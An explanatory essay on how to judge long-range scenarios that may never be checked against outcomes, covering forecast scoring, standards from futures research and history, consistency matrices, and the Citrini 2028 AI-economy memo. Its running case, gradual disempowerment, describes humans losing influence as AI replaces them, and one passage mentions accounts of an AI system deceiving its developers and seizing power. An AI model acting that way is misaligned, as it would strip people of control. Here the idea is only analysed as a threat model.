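# How to judge the quality of scenarios that may never be checked against outcomes

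## What is a scenario, and why can some never be checked?

A scenario is a description of how the present could lead to a particular future. Its authors don't claim that this will happen. Military staffs, oil companies and city planners write scenarios to prepare for futures they cannot predict. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim that some event will happen by some date, usually with a probability attached, such as "There is a 70 percent chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow." A scenario might describe Leeds slowly running short of water over thirty years because its population grows while the water company puts off repairs to the reservoirs.

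Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather by waiting a day and looking out of the window. The forecast then resolves, which means that agreed evidence settles whether a statement about the future was true. Resolution gives the forecaster outcome feedback, which means learning how good a judgment was by comparing it with what happened. People who write long-range scenarios often get no outcome feedback, and in some cases they would never get it, however long they waited.

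The word "scenario" came to planning from the film business. Herman Kahn, who worked through possible nuclear wars in detail at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, adopted it after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay". He reportedly liked the old word because it emphasised making up a story more than forecasting, as Spaniol and Rowland recount in *Defining scenario* (2019). Half a century later, planners were still complaining that nobody agreed on what the word meant, so Spaniol and Rowland searched the planning literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words in them. Six properties recurred: a scenario concerns the future, deals with outside forces that its users do not control, should be possible and plausible, takes the form of a narrative, belongs to a set, and differs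 from the others in that set in some way that matters. Word counts show how planners talk, which may differ from how they work, and the library searched leaned towards Intuitive Logics, a school in which groups build scenarios through discussion. Still, the complaint that nobody agrees on the meaning looks overdone.

A scenario set is a group of scenarios meant to be read together as alternatives. For example, Leeds might run out of water in one scenario, shrink and have water to spare in another, and pipe water in from Northumberland at great cost in a third. The people who write the set know from the start that most of the scenarios will not happen, so it is not a mistake when two of the three don't.

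Plausibility is harder to define. Here it means the judgment, with no number attached, that a scenario could happen given what is known. Planners in the Intuitive Logics school prefer it to probability because they hope it will free people to consider more extreme futures. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested that hope on 264 people with university degrees. The participants studied diagrams of the forces that drive coronavirus deaths and house prices, then gave a high and a low value for each. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. "Surprising" produced clearly wider ranges than either of the other words. The ranges for "plausible" and "probable" did not reliably differ for deaths and differed only slightly for house prices. The participants were volunteers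 from an online panel, working alone for about twenty minutes, so professional planners might do better. But if ordinary readers take "plausible" to mean roughly "probable", they will treat a plausible scenario as a kind of forecast, even if its writers did not intend one.

### How to score a forecast, and why a story is different

The standard way to score probability forecasts comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the version most people now use for yes/no events, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take the 70 percent chance of rain in Leeds. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the day stays dry, it is (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 whatever the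 weather. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for "no rain", which doubles all these numbers and makes the worst possible score 2.)

Under this rule, forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect a worse (higher) score. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say rain is certain, they can expect 0.30. Over many forecasts, the average also separates skill from just knowing how often it usually rains. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, while a person who said "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42.

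This kind of scoring works only if the forecaster gives a probability and the possible outcomes form a complete list with no overlaps, such as rain and no rain. It also requires a fair number of forecasts, because a single dry day is very weak evidence of whether 70 percent was a good estimate. Brier's colleagues were scoring forecasts for six-hour periods, so a forecaster who covered every period could collect a hundred results in under a month.

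Suppose the same scoring is applied to the thirty-year story about Leeds, and that the story has ten links, from population growth through postponed repairs to rationing. The story came without a probability, so a critic must supply one, most obviously by treating the whole story as one event that either happens or does not. Under the conjunction rule (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*), the probability that several things all happen cannot exceed the probability of any one of them. If each link has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier links have held, the full story has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If the critic forecasts 11 percent and the story fails at any link, the critic's score is about 0.01, which is nearly perfect. The score would be the same whether nine links had held or none had, so it reflects the critic's sound caution about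 long stories and carries no information about whether this one was well made.

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but it can make the story a better match for the picture people already have in mind. Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often judge probability by that match, and so rate the more detailed story as more probable. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this to futurists, whose details can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable.

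Scoring each link separately is more promising and can work for early links, but later links depend on earlier ones. If the water company repairs the reservoirs in year five, the story's account of how residents would respond to rationing is neither right nor wrong, because it was never tested. Much of a scenario's content is also its explanation of why events happen. If rationing came to Leeds after a chemical spill, a scorer would have to mark "rationing" as correct even though the explanation had failed.

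Even listing all the possible outcomes is difficult. A forecaster can always add a class labelled "anything else", but in a thirty-year forecast most of the probability may fall into it. Shell, the oil company that did much to make scenario planning popular, kept probabilities out of its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s on roughly the grounds that they require a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody has over long periods.

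### Four ways a scenario can fail to resolve

Some scenarios can be partly checked. AI 2027, a 2025 story about rapid AI progress, ties many of its claims to particular dates, so readers can check those claims as the dates pass. Other scenarios may never be checkable, for different reasons.

Some scenarios can never be checked because their starting condition never occurs. Kahn divided a possible nuclear war into contingencies and sub-contingencies and arranged them in ladders of escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought that war, so nobody found out whether it would have escalated in the order he described. Kahn described what a war might look like without claiming that one would come, so the absence of war is not evidence for or against his ladders.

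A scenario can also extend beyond the lifetimes of the people who would judge it. If engineers write a scenario this year for the Dutch coast in 2200, evidence will exist in 2200 and people may well agree on it, but the engineers will be dead, and so will everyone who paid for the work or acted on it. Outcome feedback improves judgment only if it reaches someone who still makes judgments of that kind, so much shorter horizons can have the same effect. A planner who writes a thirty-year energy scenario at fifty will probably have retired before its outcome is known.

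Other scenarios can't be checked because people don't agree on what observation would show that the end state had occurred. Suppose a scenario ends with a market town having "lost its character" by 2050. Two residents could walk down the same high street that year and disagree about whether this had happened. If one proposed counting the independent shops, the other could accept the count and still say that character was never a matter of shops. Scenario writers can reduce this problem by naming a measure in advance, but the measure may not capture what people were worried about.

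Finally, acting on the warning may prevent what it describes. An engineer reports that a bridge will give way if heavy lorries keep using it, the council bans lorries, and the bridge stands for another forty years. Perhaps the engineer was right and the ban saved the bridge. Perhaps the bridge was sound all along. The bridge looks the same in both cases. (Someone could still test the steel, which is a clue to where a substitute for outcomes might come from.)

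A warning can also help cause the outcome it describes. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank whose customers come to believe that it will fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were in order. If the same rumour had led a central bank to lend it money, a weak bank might have survived. So when people react to a story about the future, the outcome can make a bad analysis look right or a good one look wrong.

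### The running case: gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and presented a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position* (2025). Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe depend on a sudden event, such as an AI system deceiving its developers and then seizing power. This one requires neither a sudden jump in what AI can do nor an AI system that is plotting anything.

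Kulveit and colleagues begin with the present. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they would break down if they neglected people too badly for too long. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Even the cruellest regimes of the past needed people to work and fight for them.

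In the economy, firms replace workers with AI wherever it is better value, and later hand over management decisions too, because firms that hold back lose out to rivals that don't. People lose their wages, and with them much of their say over what the economy produces. In culture, AI systems come to make more of the stories, images and arguments that people take in, and even provide companionship. Ideas then spread and change with less human selection, and some of the material may succeed because it exploits human weaknesses. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If its revenue comes from taxes on AI profits instead, it has much less reason to give citizens representation, and it can use AI to run its offices and strengthen its hold over public opinion.

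Each of these, on its own, might be remedied through one of the others. For instance, voters could use the state to protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures spread from one to another. Companies that profit from replacing people will spend part of the profit on shaping policy and opinion in favour of more replacement, which makes them richer still. The scenario ends with humanity unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps permanently, and in the worst case unable to keep itself alive.

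CBS News brought the thesis to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, but there is no consensus behind it. *Gradual disempowerment*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing careers, calls the problem potentially very important but notes disagreement about how serious it is and uncertainty about what anyone could do about it.

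Of the four obstacles to resolution, a missing starting condition is the smallest problem here. The story starts when AI becomes better value than people in one role after another, and anyone can observe whether that happens. The time horizon is a bigger problem. The argument's six core claims have no dates, so a believer could still say "not yet" in 2045 or 2070.

The most basic obstacle is the lack of an agreed observable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a study that maps routes to AI disasters, says that gradual loss of control has no "single defining event". People could lose influence while elections continued and shops stayed open, and judging whether the end point had been reached would depend heavily on how one read the word "meaningfully" in its description. Kulveit and colleagues list estimating the degree of disempowerment as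 future work. Some versions do end in something visible. On one path in the mapping study, people lose their jobs and then cannot afford basic necessities, but by then the outcome would come too late to be useful as a check. A problem specific to this case is that if AI systems did come to shape culture, they would also shape the opinions of the people judging whether the thesis had come true.

People might also prevent this scenario, though Kulveit and colleagues argue that they may fail to coordinate even if they see what is happening, because each system undermines resistance in the others. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow them down, such as the public reaction to the warning itself. If people are still firmly in charge of their economies and governments in 2060, the thesis may have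 been wrong about how much human influence depends on human work. The thesis could equally have been right, with governments acting on it in time, or the process could have been slower than anyone expected, with decades still to run. The fact that people are still in charge would not distinguish between these explanations, and legislators deciding what to do about AI cannot wait until 2060 anyway. They need a way to tell a good scenario from a bad one without outcome feedback.

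## Which standards have been proposed?

Consultants, city planners and the people who pay them have the same problem as the legislators, and researchers have written several lists of standards for them. The lists are hard to compare because their criteria judge four different things: the text of a scenario, the set it belongs to, the process that produced it and its effect on readers. A critic of the three scenarios about water in Leeds could check whether the story of the city running dry makes sense by itself, or whether the three stories leave out an important fourth. The critic could also look at whom the planners consulted and what they wrote down, or at whether the water company now repairs its reservoirs. A scenario can do well on one criterion and badly on another, since a careful process can produce a dull and obvious story, and a novelist with no method might write one that leads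 to repairs.

### Judging the text

Nearly everyone who proposes a standard wants scenarios to be plausible. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, count a scenario as sufficiently plausible when there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability, and propose a set of signs of plausibility, which they illustrate with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Anyone applying this standard still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

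Many futurists call a future possible if it breaks no law of nature and doesn't require people to do what they cannot do. In *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research*, Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015) also want a causal chain that connects the future to present evidence, even if that evidence is only a "weak signal", an early and uncertain sign of change. They call a future without such a chain an "abstract possibility".

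The most developed tests for judging a text come from scholars who study the past. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, and it can never be checked because nobody can rerun history. Scholars are tempted to invent counterfactuals that support what they already believe, which *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) calls "counterfactuals of convenience". *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes six tests for separating serious arguments from the rest: clarity, cotenability, minimal rewriting of history, consistency with theory, consistency with statistics, and projectability. Some of these tests work much better than others for scenarios about the future.

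Clarity means naming the cause and the effect, and changing one cause at a time. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, considers whether Virmajoki would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. The answer depends on why it was missing. Virmajoki would have eaten bread if the children had finished the oatmeal, but probably not if nobody had gone shopping. Virmajoki's solution is to imagine the oatmeal gone and everything else unchanged. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, doubts that one cause can be changed alone in history. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. But he might well have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, and if that had toppled Castro, there would have been no missiles to bomb. Scenario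 writers can name their causes and effects, but they usually can't isolate them. In gradual disempowerment, for example, AI changes who does the work and what voters read at the same time.

Cotenability means that the principles linking cause to effect must be consistent with each other and with the starting assumption. The standard example is the economic historian Robert Fogel's argument that without railways the American economy of the nineteenth century would have grown only slightly more slowly, because people would have had a strong reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too. Virmajoki thinks the test is too strict for history, and gives the example of a bacteria culture that doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. We can ask what would have followed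 if there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, and answer 16,000, even though the growth rate rules out 8,000 at that point. The test still applies fully to scenarios about the future, because a historian can stipulate the 8,000 but a scenario has to reach it from the number of bacteria in the dish today.

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, historians should alter as few established facts as possible, which excludes giving Napoleon missiles. The rule works poorly for the future, which has no established facts to alter. The nearest equivalent, departing as little as possible from current trends, would favour scenarios in which not much happens. The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter rule, under which alternatives count as plausible only if people at the time considered them. As Virmajoki points out in *Counterfactual histories and possible futures* (2020), physicists at the end of the nineteenth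 century did not consider a fundamental change in physics plausible, although one was about to happen. Lebow notes that Ferguson broke his own rule by arguing that a bigger German army might have averted the First World War, although the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan for one. Applied to the future, Ferguson's rule would limit scenarios to what people already have in mind. To methodical critics, the causal-chain rule seems better for this purpose because it restricts where a story may start but not how far it may go.

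Two more tests require the links in the argument to fit well-established theories and statistical patterns. Lebow replies that international relations has no generally accepted theories, and asks only that writers cite the ones they rely on. Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki accepts this, and would present the pasts and futures that each theory allows side by side. Scenarios raise a further difficulty, because theories and statistics come from the past and a scenario may describe the end of the conditions that produced them. For example, the thousands of states that historians can study all needed people to work and fight, so patterns drawn from them may not hold for a state that doesn't.

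Projectability is the test most worth adopting, because it doesn't require an outcome. The critic takes the principles behind the scenario, works out what else they imply, and checks that against other observations. For example, if governments that don't need their citizens' taxes have less reason to listen to them, governments funded by oil should already listen less. Virmajoki sensibly objects that a prediction may fail because of a side assumption rather than the principle, and that social processes are so slow that decisions often cannot wait for the results. The principle also has to be worded so that evidence could count against it. Lebow cites work on Cold War scholarship which found that neither the "expansionist" nor the "defensive" theory of Soviet behaviour met that condition.

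Historians can also apply all these tests more easily, because they have hindsight. President Kennedy believed that Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba because Khrushchev doubted his resolve. According to Lebow, evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggested that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve. Khrushchev kept the shipments secret because he expected Kennedy to send the navy to stop them. Historians can now check a claim about the crisis against archives on both sides, but people who write scenarios, like Kennedy at the time, have to judge without that kind of evidence.

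Lebow lists eight tests, some of them adapted from Tetlock and Belkin. One of his additions, which is important for gradual scenarios, is that writers should consider what might later push history back to its old course. For example, two historians he discusses think Spain would almost certainly have conquered England if the Spanish Armada had landed an army in 1588. But the next king, Philip III, was far less capable and would have inherited an overstretched empire, so the English would probably have thrown the Spanish out fairly soon. Gradual AI scenarios fail this test if, as Jedlička complains, they omit the feedback that would slow them down. Lebow thinks his tests help researchers weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot show that a surviving one is true.

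### Judging the set, the process and the effect on readers

Kuusi and colleagues wrote for a young academic field that had no agreed way to tell good work from bad. They judge what they call a Futures Map, meaning all the pictures of the future that a project produces and the paths between them, which is roughly a scenario set with its supporting analysis. A well-organised process gives the map "internal validity". Its "external validity" depends on six criteria:

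1. *The scope of the possible futures that might be relevant.* Adding a relevant possibility improves the map even before anyone has checked the evidence for it. A planner in Leeds who adds a story about a chemical spill closing the main reservoir has improved the set at once.
2. *Whether it includes the most important futures.* Ten variations on a dry summer don't make up for leaving out the spill, if the spill would do the most harm.
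3. *Whether the futures cover all kinds of causally relevant facts.* This includes weak signals that point in an inconvenient direction.
4. *Whether they interpret those facts with as few scenarios as possible.* In the 1950s, weather forecasters had to leave many possibilities open for the next few days. With more data and better models, they can now cover the facts with fewer.
5. *Whether many kinds of users can understand and use the map.*
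6. *Whether its key customers can understand it and benefit from it.* These are the people whose decisions it is meant to serve.

Kuusi and colleagues insist on judging the whole map because a single piece of news can support two opposed scenarios. If a Chinese firm starts selling very cheap solar panels, it becomes more plausible that renewable energy will displace oil, but also that Saudi Arabia will pump more oil to hold solar power back. Similarly, news that AI has replaced many workers could make both gradual disempowerment and a political revolt against it more plausible. A reader who considered only one scenario in either pair would take the news as confirming it.

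The German standards deal mostly with the research process. Seven members of Netzwerk Zukunftsforschung, the association of futures researchers in German-speaking countries, formed a task force in 2010, and Gerhold and colleagues published the resulting handbook in 2015. The task force wanted to distinguish futures research from other sciences, and also from clairvoyance and science fiction. The handbook has eighteen standards in three groups. One group covers what is specific to studying the future. It says researchers should treat their images of the future as constructions made from present knowledge, and should not confuse possible, probable and preferable futures. Another group covers ordinary good scientific practice, such as stating aims, having a sound theoretical basis and letting outsiders follow each step of the reasoning. The third group concerns how useful the results are to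 the people who receive them.

Piirainen and colleagues (2012) wrote *A systemic evaluation framework for futures research* with clients in mind who want to know whether they can rely on a study's results. The framework covers a study's input, process and output, so an evaluator examines everything from the data to the reporting and implementation. Much of its appeal is that outsiders can apply it as soon as a study is finished. But documentation only shows how the researchers arrived at their scenarios, and a well-documented study may still rest on a bad assumption.

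*Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures* (Gall, Vallet and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist for engineers and designers who have no time to build scenarios and want to choose existing ones. It covers how the scenarios were made, their general attributes, their content and their presentation. Eleven of its criteria come from earlier literature and thirteen from six interviews and a workshop. Some are practical, such as the number of scenarios in a set. Two push people into either-or thinking, twenty are too many to work with, and most of the interviewees had used three to five. One interviewee thought eighteen indicators were too many for a group assessment. The checklist has twenty-four criteria, so it may be too long for a group, though a designer might go through it alone.

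The table shows where the four longer lists overlap. A dash means that a list has no separate criterion of that kind.

| Standard | Judges | Tetlock and Belkin | Kuusi and colleagues | German standards | Gall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story could happen, given what is known | Text | Fit with theory and statistics | Causal chain from present evidence | Sound theoretical basis | Plausibility |
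| Its parts fit together | Text | Cotenability | Consistent reasoning | – | Consistency |
| The set covers the important alternatives | Set | – | Criteria 1, 2 and 3 | – | Range and distinctness |
| The set is small enough to use | Set | – | Criterion 4 | – | Number of scenarios |
| Outsiders can follow how it was made | Process | – | Open justification | Transparency at each step | Transparency |
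| People with varied knowledge took part | Process | – | – | Several disciplines, plus practitioners | Varied backgrounds |
| Readers can understand and use it | Effect | – | Criteria 5 and 6 | Practical relevance, suitable format | Relevance to the user's sector |

The standards of Wiek and colleagues belong in the top row, and those of Piirainen and colleagues mainly in the rows on process. Kosow, another futures researcher, concentrates on two standards, consistency and traceability. Tetlock and Belkin's standards all fall in the top two rows because they were judging single arguments, which scholars would then dispute in print. Kuusi and colleagues leave projectability out of their six criteria. They accept that an assumed causal process can in principle be tested, but think this is often impractical for complex processes. The omission seems a real loss, because projectability comes closest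 of all the standards here to a check against real-world evidence.

### Where the standards conflict

Several of these standards conflict, most obviously plausibility and surprise. Kuusi and colleagues say an important task of futures studies is to challenge expectations, but a scenario that does this will strike many readers as implausible. The philosophers Nikolova and Todorova go further and defend images of the future that politicians usually dismiss as remote. Lebow, too, sees a use for "miracle" counterfactuals, which need not meet any real-world test, if they make researchers consider questions they would otherwise have ignored.

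Readers' sense of what is plausible also depends on how a question is worded. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when some kind of peaceful ending to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. Logically, the two questions must have the same answer, but the experts saw substantially more room for other outcomes when they thought about the violent endings.

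The causal-chain rule removes some of this conflict, since a chain of ordinary steps can lead to a very surprising ending. The gradual disempowerment scenario starts with firms choosing cheaper labour, which is ordinary, and ends with humanity unable to influence outcomes, which many people find hard to believe. A critic who rates the ending for plausibility will probably mark it down, but checking the chain is more useful because the critic has to say which step fails.

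Detail and breadth conflict as well. A team with a fixed amount of time can describe three futures in detail or thirty in outline. Kuusi and colleagues acknowledge that their fourth criterion, which favours few scenarios, conflicts with their first, which favours many. Lebow's tests contain a similar tension. He asks writers to spell out every important condition their story needs, but warns that each added step makes the whole story less probable, as with the ten-link story about Leeds.

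His solution is to ask writers whether they mean one specific world, a set of worlds with something in common, or any world other than the actual one. These can differ greatly in probability. Suppose twenty mutually exclusive paths lead to the same end state, and each has a 3 percent chance. Each path is very unlikely, but the end state has a 60 percent chance. So showing that one detailed account of disempowerment is improbable doesn't show that disempowerment itself is improbable. The account's defenders would still have to show that the other paths exist.

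Readers' interests can also conflict. A company may want a scenario set that it understands and its competitors do not. Such a set satisfies Kuusi and colleagues' sixth criterion but does worse on their fifth, and it conflicts with the German standard of transparency. Simple metaphors can make scenarios easier for everyone to understand but hide complications that matter to the decision. Readers can also be wrong about what is relevant to them. Many people who smoked in the 1950s, for example, would not have picked out a scenario about lung cancer as one they needed.

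Adding up a scenario set's ratings on every criterion can hide differences that matter to its users. Suppose one Leeds set gets 9 out of 10 for breadth and 3 for ease of use, and another gets 3 and 9. Both total 12, although the first would suit a research team and the second a council meeting. Weighting the criteria would separate them, but the choice of weights would then decide the winner. Kuusi and colleagues therefore allow only a limited kind of ranking, in which one map beats another if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. Under this rule neither Leeds set beats the other, and many real comparisons will end the same way.

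Averaging rankings from different users can give a scenario set a rank that none of them chose. In Gall and colleagues' workshop, six academics split into two groups, one playing a local authority and the other a private mobility company, and ranked four published sets of transport scenarios. The French government's set came second with the local authority and last with the company, which found nothing in some of the sets about services like its own. Averaging the two rankings would put the government's set third. The rankings themselves mean little because they came from six people playing roles for an afternoon, but averaging the same rankings from a larger group would give the same result.

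A total score also lets a scenario's strengths offset faults that nothing should offset. If a story requires Leeds to have both a water surplus and strict rationing in the same week, with no explanation, good prose and a wide range of consulted experts do not repair it. It is better to send a scenario with such a contradiction back to its authors. Breadth, detail and ease of use often come at one another's expense, so a reader learns more from their separate ratings than from the sum.

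## When is a scenario consistent, and what does that prove?

Critics can look for contradictions as soon as a scenario comes out, so consistency is the easiest test to apply in place of an outcome. The Leeds story with both a water surplus and strict rationing contradicts itself within a single week. Other contradictions appear only when you compare dates. If the reservoirs are empty on Monday and full on Friday, each day is possible by itself, but the story needs a great deal of rain in between. A story can also agree with itself and still break an outside constraint, such as the fact that Leeds cannot go on using more water than its reservoirs, rivers and pipes supply.

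Some of these outside rules are physical limits, such as the amount of rain that falls. Others are accounting identities, equations that are true by definition. A company's profit, for instance, is its revenue minus its costs. If a scenario has a company's profit doubling while its revenue and costs stay the same, a critic can reject it without knowing anything about the company.

Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, defines consistency broadly enough to cover all of these cases, as a relation between two things under a given criterion. The two things can be claims, whole scenarios or the models behind them. The criterion may be a gut feeling that the parts belong together or a formal rule. A critic using a rule of coincidence asks only whether two developments could exist side by side, while a critic using a causal rule asks whether each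 would help or hinder the other. Strict water rationing and a boom in private swimming pools could exist side by side in Leeds for a summer, but rationing would work against the boom, so the pair could pass the first rule and fail the second.

According to Kosow, critics can check consistency at four levels, namely within one scenario, across the scenarios in a set, between different versions of the same scenario (such as a story and a table of numbers), and between the models of the world underlying those versions. She tested this on two projects, one about Germany in 2030 and one about Lima's water supply in 2040. Both teams used cross-impact balance analysis, in which experts judge how strongly each development would promote or hinder each of the others, and an algorithm picks out the combinations that fit those judgments.

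On her own six-point scale, Kosow rated internal consistency at 6 for Germany and 5 for Lima. These high scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the algorithm had already applied the same criterion. Lima scored lower because the team knowingly abandoned the algorithm's structure for one of its four scenarios, to keep the support of the group working on them. Her results for the underlying models are more useful. The Lima stories and the computer simulation of the water system appeared to match, but Kosow rated the agreement between the models behind them at only 2. The German team never systematically compared its models. So a story and a set of numbers can look like one scenario even when they are based on different assumptions about causes.

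Kosow sees consistency as a safeguard against arbitrary scenarios, but accepts the usual view that it is necessary for plausibility and not sufficient.

### A small consistency matrix

In a simpler method, planners choose a few factors, describe several possible states of each, and rate every pair of states from 1 (total inconsistency) to 5 (high consistency). Software then uses the ratings to build scenarios, each with one state per factor, and planners end up with three to five of them (Gräßler, Scholle and Thiele, 2020, *Improving Scenario-Technique by a Semi-Automatized Consistency Assessment Based on Pattern Recognition*).

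Here is a small example about a rich country in 2050.

| Factor | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | Most adults have a job | About half do | Hardly anyone does |
| Income without work (state payments, dividends, rent) | Enough to live as people do today | A small supplement | Almost nobody has any |
| What a typical household can buy | More than today | About the same | Much less |
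| The state's main revenue | Taxes on wages | Taxes on AI companies' profits | Taxes on household purchases |

Four factors with three states each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. There are six pairs of factors, and each pair needs nine ratings, so the planners have 54 judgments to make. These are the nine for paid work and state revenue:

| | Taxes on wages | Taxes on AI profits | Taxes on purchases |
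|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults have a job | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| About half do | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Hardly anyone does | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Most of these ratings are open to argument, but the 1 is not, because a state can't get most of its revenue from taxes on wages if hardly anyone earns a wage. That rating eliminates nine of the 81 combinations, since the other two factors can be arranged in nine ways. Another clear 1 goes to the pair in which people have enough income without work to live as they do today, but a typical household can buy much less than today. It also rules out nine combinations, one of which the first 1 had already eliminated. If no other pair gets a 1, 64 combinations remain.

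Whether another pair deserves a 1 is partly a matter of taste. In one such pair, households can buy much less than today and the state gets most of its revenue from taxing their purchases. The pair looks strained, but the state could have shrunk, so a planner might give it a 2. If the planners exclude 2s as well, 58 combinations remain instead of 64. Gräßler and colleagues accept that people can hardly tell a 4 from a 5, and it may not be much easier to tell a 1 from a 2.

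Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three claims are combined. Suppose hardly anyone has a job, almost nobody has any other income, and a typical household can buy more than today. Any two of these can be true together. People without jobs could buy more than today if they had dividends, people without dividends could do so if they had jobs, and people with neither could exist but would be poor. If all three claims were true, a typical household would be buying more than today with almost no income, which it could do only until its savings ran out. Four of the 64 surviving combinations contain a contradiction of this kind, counting those in which the household can buy about the same as today, so 60 remain.

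The planners could also rate every group of three states, but that would take another 108 judgments even in this tiny example. Gräßler and colleagues ran an exercise with students that used sixteen factors, which gave 948 pairs and almost 13 million combinations. The researchers trained a neural network to sort blocks of ratings into a few patterns, such as two factors rising together. Rules drawn from the students' matrices then fill in a missing block from the patterns of related blocks. This saves a lot of work, but nobody has thought about whether the two states in a cell filled this way can coexist.

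The matrix also describes only 2050. Suppose most adults have jobs in one year and hardly anyone does the next. Each year could pass the test on its own, but the scenario's writers would still have to explain how tens of millions of people lost their jobs in twelve months. It is also a mistake to treat every tension as an error. According to Kosow, researchers who study large social transitions object that inconsistencies can be signs of change. For example, a state that still relies on wage taxes while jobs disappear loses revenue, which may lead it to tax AI companies later in the scenario.

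### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

In February 2026, a scenario about AI and the American economy drew almost every kind of consistency objection. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. Citrini, an investment research firm, developed it with Alap Shah of Lotus Technology Management and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

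Citrini calls the mechanism a displacement spiral. As AI improves, companies replace office workers with it and spend much of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers either spend less or take worse-paid jobs, where their arrival pushes down wages. Companies that sell to them lose revenue and protect their profits by replacing more workers. According to Citrini, this loop has "no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, companies cut their investment, but here weak sales give them a reason to buy more AI. In the memo's example, a company quadruples its yearly AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, but its total costs fall because it cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million.

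"Ghost GDP" is Citrini's term for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a period. In the scenario, machines do the work and their owners collect the income, but machines don't buy things as workers do. Labour's share of GDP falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. The trouble then spreads through debt, as software companies default on loans and well-paid people who lose their jobs struggle to pay their mortgages.

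Citrini published the memo on a Sunday, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points the next day. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, lists falls of 6.6 percent for the delivery company DoorDash and 9 percent for the investment firm KKR, both named in the memo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a self-published work of fiction had, perhaps for the first time, helped to cause a market dip. The memo's effect is hard to estimate. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, notes that investors were also nervous about a new fight over tariffs. IBM fell by nearly 13 percent, but Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, links that to news that Anthropic's AI could handle COBOL, an old programming language. Because the memo contained little news, Smith suspects that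 traders read it and panicked together. A prediction market on the scenario measures belief more directly than share prices do, but neither shows whether the story is consistent.

### Does the scenario break an accounting identity?

GDP is also the sum of spending on a country's output: consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise too. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, argues in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) that demand cannot collapse while productivity surges and measured output rises. The economist Brian Albrecht makes the same objection from the income side in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026). He argues that all output must circulate because every dollar of it is a dollar of income to someone.

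These objections are about consistency, so they would rule out the scenario if they held. Whether they hold depends on the dates. Citrini puts the boom in 2026 and has the economy in recession by the second quarter of 2027, after two quarters of shrinking real GDP. Demand and output can fall together without violating any accounting identity. Investment can also rise while consumption falls, as it does in Citrini's scenario, where companies keep building data centres.

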